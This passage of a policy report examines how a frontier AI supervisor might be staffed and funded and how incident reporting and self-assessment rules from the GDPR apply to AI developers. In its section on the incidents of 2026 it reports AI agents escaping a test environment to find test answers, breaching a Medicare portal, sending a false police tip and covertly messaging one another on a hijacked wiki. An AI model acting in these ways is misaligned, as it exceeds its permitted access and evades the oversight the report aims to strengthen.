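Pay is the main reason data protection authorities struggle to hire and keep specialists. Some national rules stop an authority from offering more than the standard civil service salary, and general recruitment competitions tend to attract generalists. At least eight authorities trained IT specialists who then left for private companies. One official said it was also hard to find an experienced data protection specialist without a conflict of interest, because most have links to organisations in the field. Avoiding such conflicts will be even harder for advanced AI, because many of the people best able to evaluate frontier models work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them.

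An authority without specialists depends on what the company chooses to hand over. One official told FRA that their authority lacked the skills to copy a company's server during an unannounced inspection and examine its contents. Other authorities could not afford portable forensic equipment. One authority answered almost every request for advice on new technology by pointing to the EDPB's guidelines.

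Some authorities hire contractors for skills they lack. Malta's authority uses them for difficult forensic work, and Ireland's keeps an outside company on contract to fill gaps in its IT skills. This works well for recovering files from a disk, which many firms can do. Far fewer firms can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and some of them also work for the developers. A supervisor that relies on these firms needs enough in-house experts to judge the quality of their tests.

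### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply before the Office's enforcement powers began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days before the powers started, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The two unit figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting.

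Not all of the Office's 140 staff are available for enforcement. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Much of the rest of the Office does other work, such as supporting AI research and innovation.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had over 150 staff, according to an opinion article in the European Business Review that argued for a larger EU team. That is about four times the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit. The institute has no law to enforce, so it does not need staff for fines, hearings or appeals. But it can test models only if developers agree, whereas the AI Office can demand access.

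The AI Office has hired some strong researchers, including people from Oxford, Google and the British institute, but it has been slow to fill senior posts. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's post had closed.

Isabelle Vereecken, who runs the EDPB's secretariat, was recently asked what advice she would give herself in 2018, when it was set up. She said she would "start bigger", particularly when requesting staff. Her first requests were cautious, and the workload outgrew them.

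### Who should pay

Most DPAs are funded mainly through general taxation. Ireland's is funded entirely this way, and its fines go to the treasury once a court has confirmed them. This creates a risk because the government that funds the authority is also one of the organisations it supervises. In most member states, the authority sends its budget request to a ministry, often the justice ministry, which can reduce it. One official told FRA that the ministry receiving the request ran large databases of sensitive personal data.

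The EU has the same problem, because the European Commission proposes the budget of the EDPS, which supervises the Commission. EFDPO's *Lack of resources puts enforcement of individuals' data protection rights at risk* reports that the EDPS asked twice for more staff and money for 2023, and the Commission refused. The requests were within the ceiling of the EU's long-term budget. FRA recommends giving each authority its own line in the state budget, which would at least make cuts visible.

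Another option is to charge the organisations being supervised. Most British organisations that use personal data pay an annual fee to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority. Since February 2025 the fee has ranged from £52 for the smallest organisations to £3,763 for the largest. So many organisations pay that no single company has any leverage, although ministers still set the rates. An AI supervisor funded by only ten companies could face a budget shortfall if it lost one of them. Charging for each evaluation would be riskier, because the supervisor would earn more by testing more and might hesitate to upset a regular customer.

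Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges very large online platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting it because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. Funding a supervisor through a levy therefore lets companies challenge its budget in court. Because the cap depends on profit, the same formula would raise nothing from an AI developer that loses money.

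Some authorities also receive part of the fines they collect. This arrangement seems unwise for a supervisor with very large fining powers. Ireland's €530 million fine against TikTok in 2025 was 18 times the Irish authority's annual budget. If an authority could keep such sums, companies it fined would argue on appeal that it had acted for the money.

A levy is probably still the best way to fund the supervision of a few rich developers, if parliament fixes the total for several years and the treasury collects it. The law should set a formula based on revenue. The supervisor would then receive the same amount however it treated any particular company.

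### How many people would it take?

Suppose a supervisor oversees ten frontier developers, with powers like the AI Office's and no duty to decide individual complaints. Each developer releases one major model and three smaller updates a year. Each of the supervisor's employees works 200 days a year. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to replace.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
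|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day supervision | Two people assigned to each developer | 20 |
| Major models | 10 a year, 400 working days each | 20 |
| Smaller updates | 30 a year, 50 working days each | 7.5 |
| Incident reports | 120 a year; 108 take 3 days each and 12 take 60 days each | 5 |
| Formal investigations | Three under way at any time, five people on each | 15 |
| Court cases | A small permanent legal team | 5 |
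| Testing tools and secure computing | A permanent engineering team | 12 |
| Management and support | 20% on top of the 84.5 above | 17 |
| **Total** | | **about 101** |

If 15% of posts are vacant at any time, the supervisor needs about 120 posts to have 101 people at work. The AI Office's two enforcement units would have about 111 if the Commission fills all the new posts in 2027. But those units also deal with smaller model providers and many AI systems, so they would still be short of staff.

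The figure of 60 person-months per investigation, or five people for a year, seems reasonable for an investigation that starts from nothing. The EDPB's secretariat needs an average of 3.5 people for three months, or 10.5 person-months, to prepare one binding decision in a dispute between authorities, and 6.5 people for a month to prepare an urgent decision. In both cases, another authority has already put together the file.

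The estimate depends most on how long reviews take. If they take twice as long, the supervisor needs almost 160 posts, about the number Pour Demain recommended for 2030. AI tools could shorten the reviews, though the supervisor would need to check any tool made by one of the ten developers.

A duty to decide complaints would change the total even more. Austria's authority received 3,813 complaints in 2024, or 53 for each employee and intern. At about 50 per person, handling 5,000 complaints a year would take another 100 people, roughly doubling the supervisor's staff.

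An authority staffed for its average workload will also be short of reviewers at peak times. If each major model takes eight people ten weeks to review, 20 reviewers can handle only two at once. When four developers release models in the same month, two of the models have to wait or the reviews have to be shorter. The EDPB has this problem on a smaller scale, since its lawyers have to hand over most of their other work whenever a binding decision arrives. A supervisor of frontier developers should therefore have some spare capacity, even if it looks wasteful in a quiet month.

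The cost would be modest. Ireland's authority spends about €99,000 per employee, including offices and other running costs. If a more technical staff cost twice as much per person, 120 posts would cost about €24 million a year. Computing and outside experts would add another €10 million, bringing the total to €34 million, or €3.4 million per developer. That is 0.034% of the revenue of a company that takes in €10 billion a year.

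Hiring would be harder. The supervisor would need nearly 60 technical staff if they did all the reviews and engineering, half of the day-to-day supervision, and about 40% to 60% of the work on investigations and incidents. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people in total.

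## Requiring companies to report incidents

Companies hold most of the evidence an authority needs, so lawmakers require them to report their own failures. California's data breach law took effect in 2003, the GDPR extended the idea to nearly every organisation in Europe in 2018, and the AI Act and several American states now apply it to AI developers.

A law requiring companies to report incidents has to specify what kind of event triggers a report, how serious the event must be, how long the company has to report it, and who receives the report. It also needs rules on telling the public and a penalty for failing to report. Someone must also decide what the authority will do with the reports, which most of these laws don't specify.

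### How breach notification works under the GDPR

The reporting requirement applies to personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss, destruction, alteration or exposure of personal data, whether by accident or through an attack. A hacked database counts, and so does a letter put in the wrong envelope, even if nobody is harmed.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must notify its data protection authority of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In both cases, the controller itself judges the risk. Article 33(5) requires it to keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report, and the authority can ask to see that record to check the controller's judgements.

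Under the GDPR, a controller has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, "where feasible", and must explain any longer delay. Under the EDPB's guidance, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Three days is rarely enough to find out what happened, so the controller can send what it knows and add the details later. When the controller must also tell the people affected, it must do so "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no deadline in hours.

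In cross-border cases, the controller reports to the lead authority, which does not have to publish the report. The controller normally contacts affected people directly, or makes a public announcement if reaching each of them would take disproportionate effort. If it does neither, the authority can order it to. Failure to notify is subject to the lower of the GDPR's two maximum fines. The GDPR has almost no rules on what the authority does next, so it can open an inquiry, offer advice or just file the report.

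### What the authorities receive

European authorities received an average of 443 data breach notifications a day in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from 363 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The law firm describes the authorities as "inundated". Its figures are approximate because it extrapolated from partial data for many countries, and some countries publish none. It is not sure why notifications rose, but suggests cyberattacks, media attention and newer EU cybersecurity laws that also require reporting.

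In Ireland, by contrast, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 6,521 notifications in 2025, 16% fewer than in 2024. Half concerned correspondence sent to the wrong person, and 55% posed a low risk or no identifiable risk. The DPC thinks organisations may have become better at protecting data, or may have decided that more of their breaches fell below the reporting threshold. These explanations have opposite implications, and it is impossible to tell from the total which is correct. The DPC has therefore started checking the internal breach records that Article 33(5) requires, which is the most direct test of under-reporting that the GDPR offers.

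Reports of small incidents can together justify action that no single report would. Telecoms companies also notify the DPC under separate rules, and those notifications rose by 71% to 731. Fewer than 1.5% involved more than 100 people, but about a third came from phishing, in which fraudsters trick customers into giving up passwords. The DPC therefore plans to take up account security with the whole sector in 2026.

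### Late reports and missing ones

The City of Dublin Education and Training Board, which handles Ireland's student grants, discovered malware on a web server that held applicants' data, some of it about their health. The breach affected about 13,000 people. The board notified the DPC late, and when the DPC asked it to tell the applicants, it declined to do so until 16 December 2020, more than two years after learning of the breach. In June 2025, the DPC fined the board a total of €125,000 for the weak security and the delays.

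The University of Limerick reported 12 breaches between November 2018 and January 2020, half of them involving hijacked staff email accounts. Three of the reports missed the 72-hour limit, and in three cases the university failed to tell people at high risk promptly. The DPC fined it €98,000 in December 2025, almost six years after the last report.

These fines are small and slow, but a bigger problem is that organisations have an incentive not to report. In both cases the DPC also penalised poor security, which it learned about from the organisation's own reports. An organisation that keeps quiet avoids both penalties unless somebody finds out. Germany has tried to fix this. Under its federal data protection act, an authority can use a company's breach notification in proceedings to fine it only if the company agrees, although the authority can still use evidence it finds by other means.

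There is little hard evidence on unreported breaches, but a rough comparison suggests there are many. Irish organisations filed 5,692 notifications under the GDPR in 2025, about 3.5% of DLA Piper's European total, from roughly 1% of the population. Underreporting elsewhere doesn't explain the whole gap, since multinationals with Irish headquarters report there and some countries are missing from the total. But half the Irish reports are about misdirected correspondence, and there is no reason to think that Irish organisations misdirect correspondence three times as often as others.

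Serious breaches go unreported too. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and did not tell regulators or the people affected for a year. The breach became public only after the company replaced its chief executive. An American jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstruction in 2022.

Companies can also give an authority false information during an investigation. TikTok told the DPC throughout an inquiry that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In February 2025, TikTok discovered that some of the data was stored there. It informed the DPC in April, the same month as the final decision, and the DPC had to open a second inquiry into that storage.

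### Do breach laws reduce harm?

The best-known study is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). American states passed their breach laws in different years, so the study compared changes in identity theft complaints between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. It used complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for fixed differences between states and for nationwide trends. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

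Complaints are an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain and few know how the thief got their details. A breach law might increase complaints, since people who receive a warning letter check their accounts more carefully. In that case the real benefit would be larger than 6.1%.

Later work also points to small effects. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, modelled American breaches and identity thefts from 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. They also found that security specialists learn more about breaches when state attorneys general publish the notifications. Murciano-Goroff (2019) used the age of the software on companies' web servers to measure their investment in security, and found a modest improvement.

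A 6% cut in a very common crime still spares many people. But American breach laws work largely by warning individuals, who can then cancel a card or freeze their credit. People who hear that an AI model has escaped from its test environment have no similar way to protect themselves. Most of the benefit of an AI incident report therefore has to come from what the supervisor and other developers do with it, and nobody seems to have measured that benefit.

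### The EU plan for fewer reports

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's breach rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Controllers would notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They would use a common template and a single EU portal, which would pass each report to every authority that needs it. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that the EDPB and the EDPS backed the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026.

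None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that this position keeps the 96 hours and revisits which breaches controllers must report, but notes that the 72-hour rule still applies. The Council rejected the single EU portal in favour of one in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations can start only after that.

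Raising the reporting threshold would matter more than the extra day, because it would remove a large share of notifications. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make "very little difference" to most companies, since a first report is bound to be vague and the details follow later. The higher threshold is a sensible trade for authorities that spend their time on minor incidents such as lost letters, though they would see fewer of the patterns that only appear across many small cases.

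### What AI developers have to report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. Signatories have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the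 hijacked German wiki*. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death.

A separate duty under Article 73 will cover high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, once the postponed rules for those systems apply. Under the Commission's draft guidance on this duty, a violation of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and happens on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman. The guidance does not apply to Article 55, as Freshfields points out, so model providers have less help interpreting the same definition.

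California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which sets a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois's law take effect in 2027. All three states define the term the same way.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss, alteration or exposure of personal data | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
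| Threshold | Any likely risk to people | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Injury, death or mass damage; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
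| Recipient | Data protection authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Telling others | People at high risk | No duty | Yearly anonymised summary by the state |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation |

The AI laws differ from the GDPR mainly in their threshold for reporting. Under the GDPR, a controller must report a breach if it might harm someone, but AI developers mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. Depending on the law, the AI laws also set higher fines or longer deadlines than the GDPR.

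### How the rules handled the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models had carried it out. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment to look for the answers to the test.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the state laws arguably did not require a report of the attack. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. It is also hard to show that one such attack demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until somebody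 has investigated it, and one purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. According to TNW, Article 55 of the Act applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, while OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was internal. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers and lawyers disagree about what that means for a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test (MLex, 2026).

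In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Because the effects were minor, the incident falls outside most of California's definition and probably outside the AI Act's. The closest rule is the code of practice's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but that report would have gone to Brussels. Australia's breach notification law, like the GDPR, requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. That works when the organisation is the first to know, but here the developer was in a better position to know, and the law did not require it to tell the victim.

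The third incident was much less serious. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune covered the incident in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". None of the three state laws or the AI Act appears to require a report of such an incident, and one spam message, roughly the AI equivalent of a letter in the wrong envelope, hardly deserves an emergency notice. Still, a supervisor would want to know how often this happens, because an agent contacted the police about a murder without anyone intending it to, and its developer took weeks to notice.

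Shorter deadlines might not have helped the Philadelphia police. Reporting deadlines normally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a developer that notices one after two months and reports it that day still meets the deadline. The law could instead run the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. It could also require developers to review the logs of their agents' outside activity within a fixed time, such as a week.

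A fourth case suggests that incident reporting depends heavily on someone noticing the incident. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission, which would not disclose when the report had arrived. According to Reuters reporting cited by TNW, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company made anything public. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the Act's definition at all, since it caused no obvious harm.

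Developers told the authorities about several of these incidents although no law clearly required it, and they deserve some credit for that. But a supervisor cannot rely on voluntary reports, because a company that is about to raise money or release a product may be less willing to make them.

Article 34 is the easiest part of the GDPR to copy. If an agent enters a system without permission, or acts on a real website in a way its developer did not intend, the developer should have to tell the owner within a day or two of finding out. The owner can then check for damage, which the developer may be unable to see from outside. This duty would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police, and it does not require anyone to define catastrophic risk.

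### Many trivial reports or a few grave ones

The EU's plan to raise the threshold for reporting data breaches makes sense for privacy regulators, but raising the threshold for reporting frontier AI incidents would be a mistake.

If 55% of breach notifications across Europe are low-risk, as in Ireland, authorities receive about 89,000 low-risk notifications a year. Assuming each takes one hour to handle and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, this work occupies about 56 full-time staff. A higher reporting threshold would free them for serious cases and lose very little, since a typical low-risk breach is a stranger seeing someone's phone bill.

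Suppose that ten frontier developers have a total of 12 grave incidents a year and report nine. Of the other three, two go unnoticed, and a developer's lawyers conclude that the third falls just below the reporting threshold. The supervisor then lowers the threshold, which brings in 480 minor reports a year. At half a day each, handling them takes 240 working days, or 1.2 full-time staff. This costs €240,000 a year at €200,000 per person.

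If the lower threshold also brings in the incident that the lawyers had argued was not reportable, the supervisor has in effect spent €240,000 to get that report. An early warning could let nine other developers fix the same flaw in their test environments. If there is a 1% chance that this prevents €100 million of damage, the report is worth €1 million, about four times its cost. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds unless grave incidents do much less damage than people fear or minor reports take far longer to read than assumed here.

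Fines matter mostly for developers that know about an incident and would prefer not to report it. Suppose the supervisor discovers one in ten concealed incidents. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the AI Act's maximum fine is €300 million, so the expected fine for concealing an incident is up to €30 million. Under California's law, the expected fine is up to $100,000, which is probably less than the company would spend on legal advice about whether to report.

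Neither the threshold nor the fine addresses the two incidents that nobody noticed. In the wiki case, outsiders found the problem. Hennis points out that the code of practice lists monitoring public forums among the methods a developer may use to watch its models after release. Requiring some monitoring of this kind would probably do more than shortening the deadline by another day.

### Near misses and internal use

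A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. The AI Act does not mention near misses. The code of practice mentions them three times, according to Hennis, but only as something developers should consider when they reassess their own risks. Developers do not have to report near misses to the AI Office.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has received confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it now gets around 100,000 a year. The aviation regulator usually does not penalize pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. It helps that NASA does not regulate pilots. An AI version could send near-miss reports to a body that tests models but cannot fine anyone, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

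Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. That protects people well when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but with only ten developers, a description of the model and the test will often identify the company. The protection therefore has to come from a legal rule barring the authority from using near-miss reports to impose fines. The German rule on breach notifications is a reasonable starting point. The protection should not cover deliberate concealment, or harm that a developer carelessly allowed to continue.

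Near misses rarely need a 72-hour report. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for most events, with urgent notices only for the worst, so that engineers can deal with an incident before they write about it. A developer could send a quarterly list giving each event's date, the model involved, what it did and how somebody noticed. The Philadelphia tip belongs on such a list. Regular lists would also make it easy to spot a developer that reports unusually few incidents.

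The urgent category could be a short list of events that count whether or not they cause harm. It should include theft of a model's weights, a model leaving its test environment, an agent entering someone else's system without permission, and an agent switching off its own monitoring. An engineer can usually establish within a day whether one of these has happened. Experts can argue about whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company has a strong incentive to delay that decision.

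The list must also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first users of their own most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The summaries depend on the quality of the companies' own risk assessments, and they go to a state emergency office that may not be able to judge them. Arnold and Llerena also note that some state laws restrict sharing such material with other governments. In the EU, the simplest fix would be to apply Article 55 to any model that affects systems outside the company, whether or not it is on the market.

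### Whistleblowers and other outside sources

Employees can reveal an incident that their company has decided not to report. In 2025 the DPC received disclosures from whistleblowers about a Children's Health Ireland facility at Tallaght University Hospital in Dublin. The organisation had also notified the DPC of a breach involving one child's medical file. After reviewing the disclosures, the DPC inspected the site without warning and opened an inquiry into the security of children's health records there. The notification about one file would probably not have led to an unannounced inspection. The inquiry was still open at the end of the year, so the allegations remained unproven.

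The European Commission opened a confidential online channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. It would be better to protect everyone, including contractors, because the person who notices that an AI agent has been posting on a strange website may well be an engineer who maintains servers.

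A wider reporting duty also protects employees better, because legal protection for whistleblowers often depends on their disclosing a breach of the law. If the law covers only incidents that cause deaths or a billion dollars of damage, an employee who sees an AI agent break into a government portal may have no breach to disclose.

Outsiders also need a way to report incidents. The researchers who found the German wiki could publish their findings, but someone who runs a small website and sees odd traffic from an AI agent may not know whose agent it is or whom to tell. A supervisor could offer one address for such reports and require developers to say within a few days whether the agent was theirs. It could also copy the DPC's check on unreported breaches by picking a month at random, asking each developer for its internal incident log and a sample of its agents' activity records, and comparing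 them with what the developer reported. With ten developers, the supervisor could check all of them every year.

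## Requiring companies to assess their own risks, and checking the results

Incident reports reach an authority only after something has gone wrong. To catch problems earlier, the GDPR requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data in advance and keep evidence of how they did it. The new AI laws use much the same method. Because the company writes the assessment, the authority's main difficulty is checking whether it is accurate.

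### The GDPR's accountability duties

In an accountability-based regime, companies must assess their own risks, choose safeguards and be able to prove they did both. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for following the law's basic principles and for demonstrating that it does. If an authority asks why a shop keeps customers' addresses for ten years, the shop has to justify it, without the authority first having to prove that ten years is too long.

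The most basic evidence is the record of processing that Article 30 of the GDPR requires. It lists what an organisation uses personal data for, whose data it holds, who receives the data and when it plans to delete them. Even large organisations can fail to keep one properly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that the University of Limerick, which it fined over hijacked email accounts, had no compliant record until May 2020, two years after the GDPR began to apply.

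Riskier projects need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the controller must write before it starts. Typical triggers are large-scale use of sensitive data, automated decisions with serious effects on people, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must contain at least:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes;
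3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures planned to deal with those risks.

If a DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the authority before going ahead. The authority then has eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can forbid the project. But the controller decides how much risk remains, so a controller that underestimates the risk can go ahead without consulting the authority.

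Many organisations must also appoint a data protection officer, who advises them, monitors their compliance and deals with the authority. The duty covers public bodies, as well as companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. The officer reports to top management, which may not tell the officer how to do the job or punish the officer for doing it.

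### The case for self-assessment and the case against it

A company knows its own systems far better than an authority does, and it can assess a product while its engineers can still change it. Lawmakers also don't have to rewrite general duties for each new technology. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and the Garante applied it to ChatGPT seven years later.

Lists of risky technologies go out of date quickly. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) notes that the 2021 draft of the AI Act required little of chatbots beyond transparency. Three months after ChatGPT appeared, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the text reportedly suggested classing such systems as high-risk.

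Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025) that the skills companies built for the GDPR gave them many of the tools they needed for later laws. Start-ups that handle no personal data lack this experience, according to the same article.

The best-known research in favour of this approach is *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley interviewed privacy officers and regulators in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, whose privacy laws had little in common. In both countries, companies gave senior experts room to interpret broad duties and a say in product decisions. Where the law centred on filing forms with the regulator, privacy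 staff had less influence. However, Bamberger and Mulligan mostly interviewed people known as leaders in the field, so they probably saw companies at their best.

Ari Waldman, another legal scholar, also talked to engineers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Many of them thought privacy meant encryption or notices to users, and the privacy officers' more ambitious ideas rarely reached them. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that much compliance had become symbolic. A company appoints an officer, runs a training course and fills in an assessment, and regulators and courts accept the paperwork as proof that the company protects people.

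Both accounts may be right. A company can have an excellent privacy officer whom its engineers never meet, and an interviewer who talks to only one side will miss what the other knows. A supervisor should therefore question the people who built a system as well as those who wrote the assessment.

Wolff and her co-authors expect problems with the AI Act because it relies on self-assessment and is technically difficult to enforce. They consider AI more complex and less predictable than data protection, and the GDPR's most technical and self-regulatory parts had already been hard to enforce.

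### Evidence on DPIAs and data protection officers

Hardly anyone has measured whether these assessments work. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024) reviewed the research on how organisations use them in practice and found 45 studies, only four of which were quantitative. Some of the results contradicted each other, and many of the interview studies had weak methods, so nobody can say with any confidence how much harm DPIAs prevent.

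In 2023, 25 authorities surveyed organisations and their data protection officers. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) compiles the 17,490 replies. By law, officers' tasks include monitoring DPIAs, but in the median country only 70% of respondents had given their officer that task, and in the lowest-ranked country only 31% had. Fewer than half of officers worked full-time in the role, and about a third served several organisations.

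Some data protection officers also had to check their own work. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said their officer belonged to top management. One authority found that law firms serving as a client's officer sometimes also had to defend that client in court over data protection.

The EDPB still considered the results encouraging, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers*, because most officers felt they had the necessary skills and could act independently. But organisations themselves sent in 86% of the replies. Authorities that asked as part of a formal investigation also tended to get more positive answers than those that ran large anonymous surveys. The two groups of authorities contacted different organisations, so the difference in answers doesn't prove that anyone was hiding problems. Still, a supervisor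 that asks ten named developers how well they comply should expect flattering answers.

An authority can get a company to improve a poor risk assessment by challenging it. In October 2023 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot in its Snapchat app. Snap revised its data protection impact assessment, and the ICO, satisfied with the new version, closed the case in May 2024. By then the chatbot had been available to British users for more than a year.

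### An assessment that left out the main question

Ireland's Department of Social Protection issues a Public Services Card, which people need to claim many welfare payments. Since 2013 the department has used software to turn each applicant's photograph into facial measurements and compare them with those of people already registered, mainly to catch anyone registering twice. About 3.5 million people have registered.

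The department wrote no DPIA when the GDPR took effect in 2018, on the grounds that the risks had not changed since 2013. It wrote its first in February 2020, for a software upgrade. In that DPIA, the department identified 12 risks and 20 actions, and concluded that the actions dealt with all the risks.

*In the matter of the Department of Social Protection* (Data Protection Commission, 2025) accepted the description of the system and its safeguards in the department's data protection impact assessment. But the department had not explained why matching faces was necessary or proportionate, or considered the risk that it had no legal basis for the matching. The Data Protection Commission concluded that it had none. The regulator fined the department a total of €550,000 for these and other violations, and gave it nine months to find a legal basis or stop. The department has appealed.

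The DPC found no evidence of poor security, so the department seems to have thought hard about how to run the system safely but very little about whether to run it at all. A frontier developer could easily do the same, listing dozens of safeguards for a new model without ever explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The DPC took almost four years to finish the inquiry it announced in July 2021, although anyone reading the DPIA could have seen that it contained no argument about necessity. Campaigners used a freedom of information request to get a later assessment of the upgrade by the consultancy KPMG. In June 2023, two years before the DPC's decision, they said that the photo database had no legal basis, according to The Irish Times' *No legal basis for photo database created using Public Services Card* (2023). The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish DPIAs, but publishing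 them gives the authority free help from people with a strong interest in finding gaps.

### Facebook's paid assessors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried making companies pay an outsider to check their privacy practices. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about who could see their information. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

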